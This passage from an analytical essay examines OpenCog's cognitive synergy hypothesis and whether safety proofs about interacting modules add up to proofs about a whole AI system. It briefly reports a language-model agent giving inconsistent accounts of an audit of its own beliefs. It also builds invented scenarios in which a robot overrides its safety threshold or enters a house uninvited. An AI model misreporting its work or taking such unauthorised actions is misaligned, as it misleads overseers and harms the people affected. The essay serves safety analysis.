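Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues (2015) combined PLN and MOSES for a more practical task, analysing gene expression data, which record how active different genes are. In *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination of probabilistic logic and evolutionary pattern recognition*, they used MOSES to find patterns in the data, then used PLN to generalise those patterns with the help of a biological ontology, a structured catalogue of what is known about genes.

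Suppose MOSES finds that the activity of one gene helps distinguish samples from old and young people. If the ontology puts a second gene in the same category, PLN can infer that the second gene may also be involved in ageing. The confidence would be low, but a biologist might find the suggestion worth testing.

The team presents the work as a case study. It shows that PLN can build on what MOSES finds, but it doesn't describe PLN helping MOSES in return. To show that the combination is better than either method alone, the team would also need to count how many correct discoveries each method makes on its own with the same resources.

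In a message to the OpenCog mailing list, Goertzel (2019) described PLN's reasoning over the combined biological data as "pretty ad hoc, human guided". If a person chooses which inferences to try, that person is doing part of what synergy between modules is supposed to do.

Some years earlier, the designers had described a similar partnership for virtual agents and robots. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) discusses how the processes that learn procedures and those that learn facts should help each other control them. This explanation of how the help is meant to work is useful for designing a test but cannot replace one.

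### A Minecraft agent

The pattern miner and PLN worked together in ROCCA, an agent that Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023) describe in *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*. In a simple Minecraft world, ROCCA had to find a key, unlock a house and collect a diamond to earn a reward. To make the task easier, the developers replaced Minecraft's basic movements with ready-made actions such as `go(key)`, `go(house)` and `go(diamonds)`.

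The pattern miner searches a timestamped record of what the agent has seen and done. One rule it found was that if the agent holds the key and goes to the house, it is inside one step later. The rule had a strength of 0.833, equivalent to five successes in six attempts, but a confidence of only 0.007 because the agent had little evidence for it.

Longer plans are much harder to mine. In the worst case, both the computing time and the number of observations the miner needs grow exponentially with the number of actions. Faster computers can reduce the computing time, but they don't help with the observations, because the agent has to gather each one through its own experience.

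PLN can get around the other module's bottleneck by joining short plans into a longer one, even if the agent has never carried out the whole sequence. It derived a three-step plan, with a strength of 0.833 and a confidence of 0.005, from the rules for fetching the key, entering the house and collecting a diamond.

ROCCA chooses between plans by drawing a random success rate for each, from the range the plan's truth value allows, and following the plan with the highest draw. In Geisweiller and Yusuf's example, one plan has a strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, and another has a strength of 0.7 but a confidence of 0.1. With their settings, ROCCA would choose the first about a quarter of the time. As evidence grows, the draws vary less, and the agent spends less time on plans that are unlikely to work.

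The experiment had two runs of 50 control cycles. In the first, ROCCA explored at random and earned a total reward of about 5. It then spent a few hours learning. In the second run it earned two to four times as much, depending on the random seed and other settings.

This shows that the agent as a whole can learn, but both runs used the same combination of modules. To measure synergy, the developers would need another run with the miner but without PLN. The task is also very small. If the three actions named above were the only ones, there would be 27 possible sequences of three, so a program could try them all. Geisweiller and Yusuf left a rigorous evaluation to a later paper and warned that the results might not carry over to other environments.

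ROCCA also lacked some of the interactions that matter most for safety. It did not include ECAN, which the developers planned to add later. Its control and learning phases alternated, so learning never changed a plan while the agent was choosing an action. In principle, the two phases could run in parallel.

### Demonstrations with Hyperon

The evidence for synergy in Hyperon is so far mostly anecdotal. Goertzel describes conversations in 2026 with Max, an OmegaClaw agent, and says he senses more of a mind in it than in an ordinary chatbot. In one exchange, Max criticised a mathematical paper about honesty by citing an earlier audit of seven of Max's beliefs about itself.

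Max's accounts of that audit are inconsistent. In one message, Max wrote that an outside challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs, but a later message gave the number as two. A language model produces these messages, so they are poor evidence of what the symbolic layer contributed. A more useful experiment would give the same language model the same tasks with and without the AtomSpace.

Goertzel's team has begun to plan such comparisons. After the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel wrote that the team did not yet have a suitable set of tests. He also acknowledged that the mechanisms in PRIMUS "might fail to synergize".

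### What a decisive test would need

A fair test of mutual help would run the same modules with and without the exchange and give every version the same computing resources. The results might look like these invented figures for PLN and MOSES:

| Version | Computing budget | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PLN alone | 100 units | 45 |
| MOSES alone | 100 units | 40 |
| Both, passing on only finished answers | 100 units in total | 55 |
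| Both, sharing unfinished work | 100 units in total | 70 |

Here the full system solves 25 more tasks than PLN alone, but ten of those come from having two methods available. The other 15 come from sharing unfinished work, which is the effect that cognitive synergy describes. With only 20 tasks, the same success rates would give 14 solved with sharing and 11 without, a difference that could easily be luck.

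The computing budget has to include the computing needed for one component to help another, such as running ECAN or translating PLN's statements into a form that MOSES can use. Otherwise the connected version may perform better simply because it does more computing.

The tasks should also be new to the system and its developers. Goertzel proposes to hold back some test generators until the code is final. He also wants to compare the system with specialised programs tuned for each kind of task. Such a comparison would have been useful in the 2016 experiment, which tested PLN with ECAN only against PLN without it.

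He also suggests replacing one component with a perfect substitute. If an agent keeps getting lost in a maze, the developers can give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was the problem, and if it doesn't, they should look at its planning. The same method could have clarified the 2014 result. If PLN had gained nothing from a perfect guide to the relevant facts, the team would have known that no attention system could have helped with those problems.

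Even a clear success would mainly support the weak form of the hypothesis, because the strong form also covers every other possible design. Removing modules from OpenCog can show how much OpenCog depends on them, but not that a different kind of system would need them too.

### The success of large neural models

Large neural models are the most important rival design. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that AI models' scores on language, reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks rose rapidly in 2025, but it noted growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are.

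A 2026 result bears directly on the hypothesis. According to the newsletter LifeArchitect.ai (2026), several AI systems got full marks on the six new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad on 16 July, the day they were released. The systems included the language models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

Olympiad problems are a good test of the claim that a mind needs several cooperating methods to overcome combinatorial explosions. Each step of a proof offers many choices, and most of them lead nowhere. The language models found their way through without separate counterparts to PLN, MOSES and ECAN. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, also got full marks, so general-purpose models at least kept up with a system built for proofs. (The exam cannot show which is better, because none of them could score any higher.)

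Success in mathematics doesn't refute the strong form, which concerns general intelligence. An olympiad problem has a precisely stated goal, and solving it doesn't require a system to remember its own experiences or act in an unpredictable world. But the progress extends to language and coding, and this breadth makes the claim of necessity in the 2009 hypothesis (its "must") considerably less plausible.

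Defenders of synergy can reply that the leading systems now combine neural networks with tools, memory stores and proof checkers. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes agents that plan several steps ahead, reflect on their outputs and use external tools. Some agents have a second model judge whether they have achieved the user's goal, and they continue if they have not. On this view, AI developers have rediscovered the value of combining different processes.

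The reply is partly right, but most of these connections are much looser than those in OpenCog. A calculator returns a result, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and the judge model assesses the agent's finished response. None of them continues the main model's unfinished reasoning.

Some newer agents come closer. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares two agents based on language models. One keeps all its work in a single growing history, while the other has four reasoning stages that can all read from and write to a shared memory pool. To answer, the second agent must submit an entry that a worker has already put in the pool rather than write a new one.

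Like the AtomSpace, this pool lets one stage build on what another has left there, but its entries are blocks of text that a stage requests by their identifiers. OpenCog's modules also share numerical values, through which they affect each other's work while it is in progress. In the noisy smokes problem, ECAN kept changing the STI values that determined where PLN would look next. OpenCog also combines very different methods of learning and reasoning, whereas the newer agent's stages all rely on language models.

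The defenders' reply therefore supports the weak form much better than the strong one. If looser connections are enough, developers can choose whether to let modules rewrite each other's working memory, and can consider how hard that would make the system to check. To support the strong form, the defenders would have to name in advance a task that loosely connected systems cannot do with feasible resources, then show that closely connected modules can do it.

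## When safety proofs about parts add up to a proof about the whole

The difficulty of checking closely connected modules depends on what the proof about each one has to assume about the others. Computer scientists have studied such assumptions since the 1970s, mainly for ordinary programs that run concurrently and share memory. They have found methods for combining separate proofs into a proof about the whole system, but also some kinds of properties for which this often fails.

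### Proofs that rest on assumptions

The usual approach is assume-guarantee reasoning. A developer proves that a module is safe under some assumption about the other modules, then proves that they satisfy it.

Suppose a lift must never move with its doors open. One controller runs the motor and another opens the doors. The developer proves that the motor controller never breaks this rule as long as nothing has broken it so far, and proves the same for the door controller. This reasoning is sound, although it looks circular because each proof relies on the other. If the lift ever moved with its doors open, there would be a first moment when it did, and at that moment either the motor started or the doors opened. The motor controller's proof rules out the first case, and the door controller's proof rules out the second.

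The argument relies on there being a first moment of failure, which every violated safety property has. It doesn't work for requirements that something good must eventually happen. For example, if each controller has to send a "ready" signal once it has received one from the other, both can obey this rule forever without sending anything.

The lift argument also assumes that each controller checks and acts in a single step. If the motor controller reads "doors closed" and the doors open before the motor starts, its check is out of date, just as the cash machine's was. A proof about a module that shares memory with others therefore has to cover everything those others might do between its steps.

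### Checking every step against every assertion

*An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) gives a method for combining proofs about modules into a proof about the whole program. A proof in this system attaches an assertion to each point in a program. The assertion is a statement about the variables that must be true whenever the program reaches that point. The developer first proves each module correct as if it ran alone, then checks that no step that changes the memory can make an assertion in another module's proof false. For example, adding 1 to x is safe if another module's proof contains the assertion `x ≥ y`, but it would make the assertion `x = y` false.

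Suppose a shared counter x starts at 0. Module A adds 1 and module B adds 2, each in one indivisible step, and the developer wants to prove that x ends at 3. Considered alone, A starts with x at 0 and leaves it at 1. B's step can make both of these assertions false, so the first attempt at a proof fails even though the program is correct. The remedy is to weaken the assertions so that they allow for either order:

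| Module | Before its step | After its step |
|---|---|---|
| A | x is 0 or 2 | x is 1 or 3 |
| B | x is 0 or 1 | x is 2 or 3 |

Four checks remain. Two are for B's step, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. If A has not yet acted, x is also 0 or 2, so it must be 0. B's step changes it to 2, so A's assertion that x is 0 or 2 still holds. If A has already acted, x must be 1, and B's step changes it to 3, so A's assertion that x is 1 or 3 still holds. The two checks on A's step work in the same way. When both modules have finished, x is 1 or 3 by A's assertion and 2 or 3 by B's, so it is 3.

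The proof depends on the steps being indivisible. If the modules read x, add to it and write it back in separate steps, both can read 0, and x may end at 1 or 2.

The same method finds the fault in the joint bank account. After a machine checks the balance and before it pays out £80, its proof relies on the assertion that the balance is at least £80. The other machine's payment can make this assertion false. Weakening the assertion doesn't help this time, because any version that stays true after the other payment is too weak to justify paying out £80. Owicki and Gries point out that a failed check means either that the program is wrong or that the proof is inadequate, so someone has to work out which.

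The method saves a great deal of work. Each cash machine has two steps and three assertions, one before each step and one at the end, so comparing one machine's steps with another's assertions takes six checks. Ten machines need 540 checks in all, compared with 2.4 quadrillion orders in which their steps could run.

Owicki and Gries report that, in a restricted sense, the method can also prove the correctness of every program one would expect to be able to prove correct. Some proofs need extra variables that record what has happened so far without affecting the program. Gries applied the method to a garbage collector designed by Edsger Dijkstra and colleagues, which reclaims unused memory while another program is changing the same memory. Sharing a memory therefore does not rule out a proof in principle. But these were short programs whose code did not change, and whoever did the proof could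 read every line of every module.

### Stating the interference in advance

The Owicki–Gries check compares finished proofs, so a developer who changes one module has to compare its proof with all the others again. In *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, Jones (2016) calls the method "non compositional" even though it first proves each module separately. His own alternative dates from 1983. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, he objected that a check left to the end can expose a wrong assumption after people have already built a great deal of work on it.

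His rely-guarantee method adds two conditions to each module's specification. The rely-condition describes the changes by other modules that the module has to tolerate. The guarantee-condition describes the changes that the module itself may make. Both conditions compare an earlier state of the memory with a later one. Modules A and B can run together if

`guarantee of A ⇒ rely of B`

`guarantee of B ⇒ rely of A`

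where `⇒` means "implies".

Jones's main example is a search for the first item in a list that has some property. Suppose the delivery robot keeps a log of ten streets in the order it will reach them, and needs the first icy one. One module searches the odd-numbered entries and another the even-numbered ones. They share a number t, the earliest icy entry found so far, which starts at 11 to mean "none". Neither module can write to the log. With t' for a later value of t, each module has these conditions:

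`rely: t' ≤ t, and the log entries do not change`

`guarantee: if t' ≠ t, then t' < t and entry t' is icy`

The two modules are compatible because each relies only on the other never raising t and never changing the log. Suppose entries 4 and 7 are icy. If the odd module finds entry 7 first, it sets t to 7, and the even module then lowers t to 4. If the even module finds entry 4 first, it sets t to 4, and the odd module can stop before it reaches entry 7. Either way, t ends at 4.

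The odd module could break the guarantee by acting on an old value of t. It could compare 7 with a t of 11, then write 7 after the even module has set t to 4, which would raise t. One of Jones's designs prevents this with a separate process that controls t and accepts a new value only if it is lower than the current one. A developer can then rewrite the odd module without reading the even module's code, as long as the new version meets the same conditions.

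Now suppose that a single module searches the whole log while a correction module updates it with new weather data. The search still relies on the entries not changing. The correction module guarantees that every change makes an entry more accurate, which is sensible but doesn't imply that the entries stay the same, so the rule rejects the combination.

The rule is right to do so. The search may pass entry 2 while it is marked dry, the correction module may then mark it icy, and the search will still report entry 4. The proof about the search module is still valid, but its assumption is now false.

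The developers could make corrections wait until the search has finished. They could also settle for proving only that every entry before the reported one was dry when the search module read it. They can still prove this with the correction module running, but it may not be enough for a robot about to drive down the second street.

Because the conditions are part of the specification, developers discover this clash before writing the code. But the conditions depend on how the modules store their data. In another version of the search, Jones replaced t with two numbers, one for each module to write, and found that his earlier proof that the modules could coexist no longer applied. He had to redo the proof, which he says was not difficult. He also acknowledged that the method had so far worked only for a narrow class of problems and did not yet deal with deadlock, in which modules wait for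 each other forever.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

A safety property concerns one run of a system at a time. Some requirements compare different runs, and these are harder to carry over from the parts to the whole.

Suppose the robot's route must not reveal whether a customer is away. A neighbour sees the robot turn left while the customer is away. Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the route revealed this, because that depends on whether the robot might also have turned left if the customer had been at home.

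McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows that many security requirements are of this kind. If the robot can turn left or right whether the customer is at home or away, there are four possible combinations, and a neighbour who sees the turn cannot rule out either possibility. If two combinations are removed, so that the robot turns left only when the customer is away and right only when the customer is at home, the turn reveals whether the customer is at home. Removing possible runs can never break a safety property, because the remaining runs are still free of the bad event. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later called requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties".

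One consequence is that a well-known composition principle for assume-guarantee proofs, due to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, does not apply directly to these requirements. A simple encryption device shows what can go wrong. It takes two secret bits, a and b, and generates a random bit r. It sends r out on a secret channel and publishes

`a ⊕ b ⊕ r`

where `⊕` gives 1 if exactly one of its two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Since r is random, the published bit reveals nothing about a or b. Now someone connects the secret output to the secret input b, so that b equals r. The device then publishes

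`a ⊕ r ⊕ r = a`

The new wire only joins one secret channel to another, which looks harmless, yet it puts every secret bit a on the public channel.

The trouble comes from feedback, where a system's output returns to it as input. McLean compared several requirements, all of which still hold when two systems merely run side by side. The table shows what happens to four of them when both systems meet the same requirement and one passes its output to the other, in a chain or with feedback.

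| Requirement | What must remain possible | In a chain | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any public activity together with any secret activity | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | The same public activity with no secret activity | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | The same public activity with other secret inputs | Survives | Depends on the systems |
| Generalized noninference | The same public activity with no secret inputs | Survives | Depends on the systems |

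Developers can choose a requirement that still holds when systems are connected. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness, which holds for the connected systems as a whole if it holds for each of them. Developers can also restrict how the systems are connected. Noninterference, for example, requires that secret activity have no effect on what the public can see. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that this property is preserved when there is no feedback. They also found a special way of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

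Both choices limit what the system can do. Separability is simple and strong, but McLean notes that it suits only systems where public events cannot affect secret ones. Avoiding feedback is even harder in a design like OpenCog's, where a module's output can return to it through any other module that uses the shared memory.

### Two harmless sets and one rule

Separate checks can also miss a danger that involves no secrets and no timing. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) represents the abilities of AI agents as items in a directed hypergraph, where rules connect the items. A rule may have several premises, and it yields its conclusion only when all of them are present. The closure of a set of items consists of those items and everything the rules can produce from them.

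Spera's proof needs only three items, `u1`, `u2` and a forbidden item `f`, with one rule that produces `f` from `u1` and `u2` together. Then:

`closure of {u1} = {u1}`

`closure of {u2} = {u2}`

`closure of {u1, u2} = {u1, u2, f}`

An agent with only `u1` cannot reach `f`, and neither can an agent with only `u2`, but the two together can. In the robot's case, `u1` might be knowing when a customer is away, `u2` knowing where the spare key is, and `f` knowing how to get into the empty house. This could not happen if every rule had a single premise, because any chain of rules leading to `f` would then start from one item, and the agent with that item could reach `f` alone.

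The theorem is correct, but as Spera acknowledges, the observation behind it is old. Logicians knew it from rules with several premises, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. Spera's contribution is to apply this observation to AI agents.

The paper concludes that checking components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety. This is true if the check covers only what each agent can reach alone. In Jones's style, a safety proof for the agent with `u1` would include the condition that nobody supplies `u2`, and the combination would then fail because the other agent supplies `u2`. The example therefore shows why assumptions have to be written down, but it doesn't show that separate proofs can never add up.

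It is also easy to check the whole hypergraph if all the rules are known and fixed. An algorithm gives each rule a counter for its missing premises. Whenever it reaches a new item, it lowers the counter of every rule that needs that item, and when a counter gets to zero, it adds the rule's conclusion. The time this takes is at most proportional to

`n + m × k`

where n is the number of items, m the number of rules and k the largest number of premises in any rule. A million items and five million rules with up to three premises each would take about 16 million basic operations, which is little work for an ordinary computer. A new rule can make a previously safe set unsafe, so the developers would have to repeat the check before allowing one.

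Some of the paper's other claims need more caution. For instance, Spera calls it computationally hard to decide whether a set is minimally unsafe, meaning that it can reach something forbidden but removing any one item would prevent this. But the fast algorithm can decide this by running once on the whole set and once with each item left out. Listing all such sets can take very long, however, because there may be an enormous number of them.

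Rules with several premises are common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of tasks involving several software tools, from two public collections, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several things at once. This figure does not measure how often such steps lead to anything forbidden. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and states that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need this kind of check.

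### What a recent success required of the interfaces

Separate proofs add up to a proof about the whole for some quite intricate software. In *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) verified a hash map, a table that looks up values by their keys. They wrote one module in C, which lets programmers handle memory directly, and the other in Owlang, a small language modelled on Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that use memory they have given up. They aimed to prove that the combined program never makes errors such as using invalid memory or dividing by zero.

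The two modules depend heavily on each other. The C module keeps an array of ten buckets, each of which can point to a list that the Owlang module manages. To encrypt a stored value, the C module calls the Owlang module to find it, and the Owlang module calls the C module back to encrypt it. Wu and colleagues nevertheless proved each module safe separately. They also proved that their compilers preserve this safety in the machine code, and that the two pieces of machine code are safe when linked. The proof assistant Rocq checked all of these proofs.

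This worked because the interface between the modules specifies what each must provide at every call. To choose a bucket, an Owlang function divides the key by the number of buckets and returns the remainder. The C module must therefore never pass it a bucket count of zero, and the function must return a number smaller than the bucket count, or the C module would read outside its array. The interface also specifies which module may use each piece of memory. Once the Owlang module passes a value to the C module, the Owlang module may not use that value until the C module passes it back. Everything else about a module, including the internal facts on which its proof depends, can stay hidden from the other.

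These conditions are modest because the modules take turns. While the C module encrypts a value, the Owlang module waits for the result, so neither changes the memory while the other is running.

Systems that run at the same time need further conditions, even if they share no memory and only exchange messages. Barbanera (2026), in *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways*, connects such systems by turning one participant in each into a gateway that forwards certain messages and otherwise behaves as before. He proves that the connected system keeps several properties of the original systems, including freedom from deadlock, if the forwarding plan also has those properties and the gateways meet certain conditions. One condition is that whenever a gateway can take an action unrelated to forwarding, it must have no other option at that point. Without this rule, one gateway may forward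 a request just as the other is sending a different message of its own, and the request may never be read.

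## Why OpenCog's modules fail those conditions

The module proofs that combined to cover the whole system all relied on limits to what the other modules could do. OpenCog's design sets few such limits, so the system can take a harmful action even when every module works as specified. The two cases below are invented, and nobody has observed either in a running OpenCog system, but each step follows the published design.

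### Thirty forgotten records

Suppose the delivery robot is again deciding whether to leave a parcel with a neighbour, using a procedure that MOSES wrote. PLN puts the probability that this is harmless at 0.78. The goal system allows an action only if that probability is at least 0.85, so the robot keeps the parcel for now.

The case assumes that PLN estimates probabilities from whatever records are in memory. Goertzel describes the virtual dog doing this when it looks through its memory of earlier requests before asking Bob for food.

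The robot's memory holds 100 records of past actions, 35 of which describe non-routine actions that did harm. The robot rarely considers such actions, so no module uses these records and their long-term importance falls. ECAN then forgets 30 of the 35. It keeps the 15 records of harmless non-routine actions because MOSES often uses them as examples of procedures that worked.

| | Before | After |
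|---|---|---|
| Records in memory | 100 | 70 |
| Harmless actions | 60 | 60 |
| Non-routine actions | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless non-routine actions | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless share of non-routine actions | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| PLN's estimate for the parcel | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The deduction formula now gives `0.72 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87`. The goal system allows the action, and the robot leaves the parcel. If the original 100 records were a fair sample, about 22 in 100 such actions do harm, but the new estimate implies only 13.

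Every module met its specification. ECAN removed the records with the lowest long-term importance, and PLN applied its formula correctly to the rest. MOSES produced a program that satisfied its criterion, and the goal system enforced its threshold.

PLN's own safeguards would not help either. The consistency check passes because the 70 remaining records form a possible memory. The conclusion's confidence may not change, because in PLN's simplest approximation it depends only on the two premises, that the action is probably routine and that 45 of 50 routine actions were harmless, and ECAN has changed neither. Forgetting 27 of the 30 records would have been enough to reach the threshold.

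ECAN arguably did fail, because the aim of forgetting is to keep enough Atoms to regenerate whatever is useful, and nothing can regenerate the lost records. But whether a record is useful depends on what PLN will need later, so if ECAN's specification includes that aim, a developer can no longer check ECAN without looking at PLN.

### One set of evidence, counted twice

In the second case, the system keeps every record. Goertzel's overview describes a robot that must predict whether a new playmate will visit regularly. If PLN can't reach an answer, it can give MOSES lists of the people who came back and those who didn't, and MOSES can search for a procedure that tells them apart. MOSES might find that older men wearing ties tend not to return. The system can translate that procedure into a logical rule, which PLN might extend to a man in a tuxedo.

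MOSES learns the rule from records that PLN already has. Suppose the delivery robot has left ten parcels in porches, and nine arrived safely. With k at 10, PLN gives the statement "parcels left in porches arrive safely" a strength of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/20, or 0.50. MOSES finds the same pattern in those records, and the system converts it into a second statement, also with ten pieces of evidence. If PLN merges the two statements as independent, it counts each parcel twice, for a total of 20, and the confidence rises to 20/30, or 0.67.

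The robot has made no further deliveries, and the strength is still 0.9, so the result looks normal. A goal system that required a confidence of at least 0.6 would now allow the action. If MOSES found the pattern again every night and PLN merged it each time, the confidence would reach 0.91 after nine nights.

PLN's trails could prevent this only if the conversion passed on the list of records behind MOSES's rule. The suggested limit of 10 or 20 entries would be enough for a rule learned from ten records, but not for one learned from 500.

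*Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination* describes how the OpenCog team built the route from MOSES to PLN for gene data. PLN also drew on a separate biological catalogue, which can add real evidence. The danger arises when both modules learn from the same records. According to the designers' dependency tables, PLN can request new patterns if there is adequate data about the concepts involved. That condition covers the amount of data but not whether PLN has already counted it.

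### No narrow interface

In the verified hash map, one module called the other and waited for a result, so a few conditions at each call were enough. OpenCog's modules have far more ways to affect one another. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, an active item in memory can in principle act on every other item. It can delete or activate another item, create a new one or, if the other item is an action, make the system carry it out. Most of these combinations have no effect, but a proof has to cover every one that might.

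The dependency tables show that ECAN's importance values may influence MOSES while it scores candidate programs and while it builds the template of knobs it will vary. Both steps are part of MOSES's search, so a proof about the search has to allow for values that change for reasons unrelated to it.

The designers want this closeness. According to the 2017 paper, a subsystem that gets stuck should be able to pass on its partial solution in enough detail for another to use it. An interface that hid all unfinished work would prevent that. Making the modules take turns would also go against the design, because Goertzel and colleagues say in their Hyperon paper that human-like cognition needs all these processes to run concurrently in the same large AtomSpace.

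Even a complete list of the Atoms that pass between modules would not fully show how a system uses them. Goertzel writes in his overview that the meaning of a rule such as `Context AND Procedure → Goal` lies largely in the patterns of activity that ECAN produces around it. Two systems could therefore hold the same rule with the same truth value and use it differently.

### Tolerating too much

Developers could use rely-guarantee reasoning to write these dependencies down. With eight functions, they would have only 56 pairs of conditions to compare. It is much harder to find conditions strong enough for one module's proof and weak enough for the others to meet.

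For the forgotten records, the developer could start with this condition for PLN:

`rely: no record of harm disappears`

That would rule out the first case, but ECAN's rule for forgetting doesn't guarantee it. The developer could then weaken the condition to match what ECAN might do in one round:

`rely: at most 30 of the 100 records disappear`

ECAN can meet this condition, but the proof now has to allow for the loss of any 30 records. Even if PLN's estimate that the action is 80% likely to be routine stays fixed, the result could range from 0.66 to 0.92. It is lowest if the lost records are 30 of harmless routine actions, and highest if they are all five of harmful routine actions and 25 of harmful non-routine ones. Since 0.85 is within that range, the developer cannot prove that the robot will keep the parcel.

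The calculation covers only lost records. Other modules can also add records, revise truth values and change what counts as routine, and each of these changes can widen the range.

The dependency tables list many such changes as help. In one entry, the flow of importance among subgoals determines which of them the system uses and which it forgets. The system could forget a subgoal such as "check the path for ice" this way. In another, goal refinement gives MOSES a more precise criterion, so a proof about MOSES cannot assume a fixed criterion. A condition that forbade these changes would also forbid help that the designers want.

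### Dangers that need several modules

Spera's theorem concerns rules that need several premises at once, and OpenCog's central rule for choosing actions is one of them. Concept formation can supply its context, MOSES its procedure, and goal refinement its goal.

Suppose concept formation gives the robot the context "customer away", which helps it avoid wasted trips. MOSES has produced a procedure for opening a door with a spare key, intended for customers who have asked for this. Goal refinement adds the subgoal "get the parcel indoors", which is sensible when it rains. Each is useful, and someone testing one module at a time would find nothing wrong. If the system combines all three in one rule, the robot may let itself into an empty house uninvited.

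Checking modules in pairs would not be enough to rule this out, because some entries in the dependency tables involve more than two functions. According to one entry, which involves four, MOSES can help concept formation by searching for good blends of concepts, using knowledge from PLN and ECAN in its scoring.

Spera's fast check could find the danger of the empty house if someone had listed the three items, the rule and the forbidden result, but it would not find the danger of the forgotten records. In Spera's framework, an ability stays available once the system has it, and every subset of a safe set is also safe, so removing items can never create a danger. In the robot's case, removing 30 records created one, because the robot's permission to act depends on a proportion that improves when bad records are deleted. A developer could add items to represent missing records, but would first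 have to know which missing records matter.

### A growing set of rules

Any check of a set of rules goes out of date if the system keeps adding to them. In Hyperon's version of CogPrime, people write the first MeTTa code for each process, and the system then learns code that fills in the details. The Hyperon paper's list of processes also includes sets of rewrite rules that rewrite one another.

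PLN's inference control is meant to grow as well. The system would first make simple inferences, then look for sequences of steps that had worked well in particular contexts. It would reason about why they had worked and use the results to build new sequences for new problems. After a year, PLN's formulas might be unchanged, but the process that selects their premises would differ from the one the developer checked.

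Modules also add to the growth by helping each other. According to the tables, map formation creates new procedures that MOSES can use as building blocks. A proof about every program that MOSES can write with its current blocks doesn't cover programs that use the new ones.

Checking may still be feasible as the system grows. Spera shows that testing whether one new rule keeps a safe set safe takes at most about as long as checking the whole hypergraph once, and much less if one of the rule's premises is unreachable. A full check took about 16 million operations in the earlier example, so a system of that size adding 1,000 rules a second would need up to 16 billion operations a second, which is heavy but conceivable.

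New concepts are harder to deal with than new rules. The check compares what the system can reach with a list of forbidden items. If map formation has just created a concept, nobody has yet decided whether it belongs on that list.

### Tests that go out of date

When developers cannot prove a property, they usually test for it. Suppose they try the robot on 1,000 decisions and it never breaks the safety rule. A standard calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound holds only if later decisions resemble the tested ones. If the developers ran the test with all 100 records in memory, the result is weak evidence about the robot's decisions after ECAN has forgotten 30 of those records.

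The system's own tests have a similar weakness, because the modules whose mistakes they should catch also help determine what they cover. The dependency tables include simulation as a proposed way to try out MOSES's candidate procedures using few resources. But PLN often has to supply data for setting up the simulation, and ECAN indicates which parts to run in more detail. If ice has low importance, the simulation may model the path in little detail, and a procedure that fails on ice may pass.

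Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that general intelligence depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built. If they are right, a small change in one module could alter behaviour that the developers had already tested.

It is also hard to locate a fault by testing the whole system. In a comment under their post, Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, points out that planning relies on several mental processes, so when a brain-injured person has trouble planning, it is very hard to tell which process is damaged. Goertzel replied that an AGI has an advantage here, since researchers can look inside it, make small adjustments and see the effects. For example, a developer could restore the 30 forgotten records and run the decision again.

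### Hard to analyse, but not impossible

Goertzel's reply points to the main weakness in any claim that these interactions cannot be analyzed. A property is emergent if the modules produce it together and no module has it alone. This does not rule out predicting the property from a description of all the modules. The estimate of 0.87 came from ECAN and PLN together, and predicting it took a few counts and one formula.

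Both failures can also be repaired once someone has noticed them. The system could keep running totals when it forgets individual records, and MOSES could pass on a list of the records behind each rule. These repairs show that the interactions can be studied, though they would not rule out other failures of the same kind.

A more general argument for impossibility starts from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem applies to MeTTa because MeTTa can express any computation, but it applies equally to C, the language of one half of the verified hash map. Developers can still prove properties of particular programs, or reject any program they cannot prove safe.

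In the first case, all four specifications held, but the robot carried out an action when its full history put the chance of harmlessness below 0.85. This proves that the specifications do not imply the safety property that the robot never carries out such an action. More careful proofs of the same specifications cannot change that. The developers would need different specifications, or a check that covers several modules at once.

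These obstacles suggest that suitable specifications will be hard to find and that many of them would block some of the help listed in the tables. To show that modular analysis of OpenCog is impossible, a critic would have to prove that every specification strong enough for safety also blocks something general intelligence needs. Nobody has shown which of the 46 forms of help in the tables general intelligence requires.

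### How much of this exists in working software

Much of the argument rests on design documents, including the dependency tables. OpenCog's GitHub page lists PLN, the attention system and the original MOSES among its "fossils", which it describes as abandoned experiments that were educational but "turned out to be unworkable". The AtomSpace was still active in 2025, and SingularityNET is developing Hyperon separately.

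The noisy smokes experiment and the gene study confirm that some of the routes between modules exist in working software, but they do not show how often harmful effects would travel along them in a capable system.

If the modules in the finished system help each other in only a few of the planned ways, the system will be easier to check than it appears from the tables. Once the modules run together in Hyperon, developers could measure part of the risk directly. They could copy the AtomSpace before each round of forgetting, test the robot on the same decisions with the copy and with the AtomSpace after forgetting, and count how often it acts with one and refuses with the other.

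## Ways to restore module-by-module checks, and what they cost

Aircraft designers faced a version of OpenCog's problem when they moved several control programs onto one shared computer. Before that, the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) and the other functions each ran on its own computer, so a fault in one rarely spread to another.

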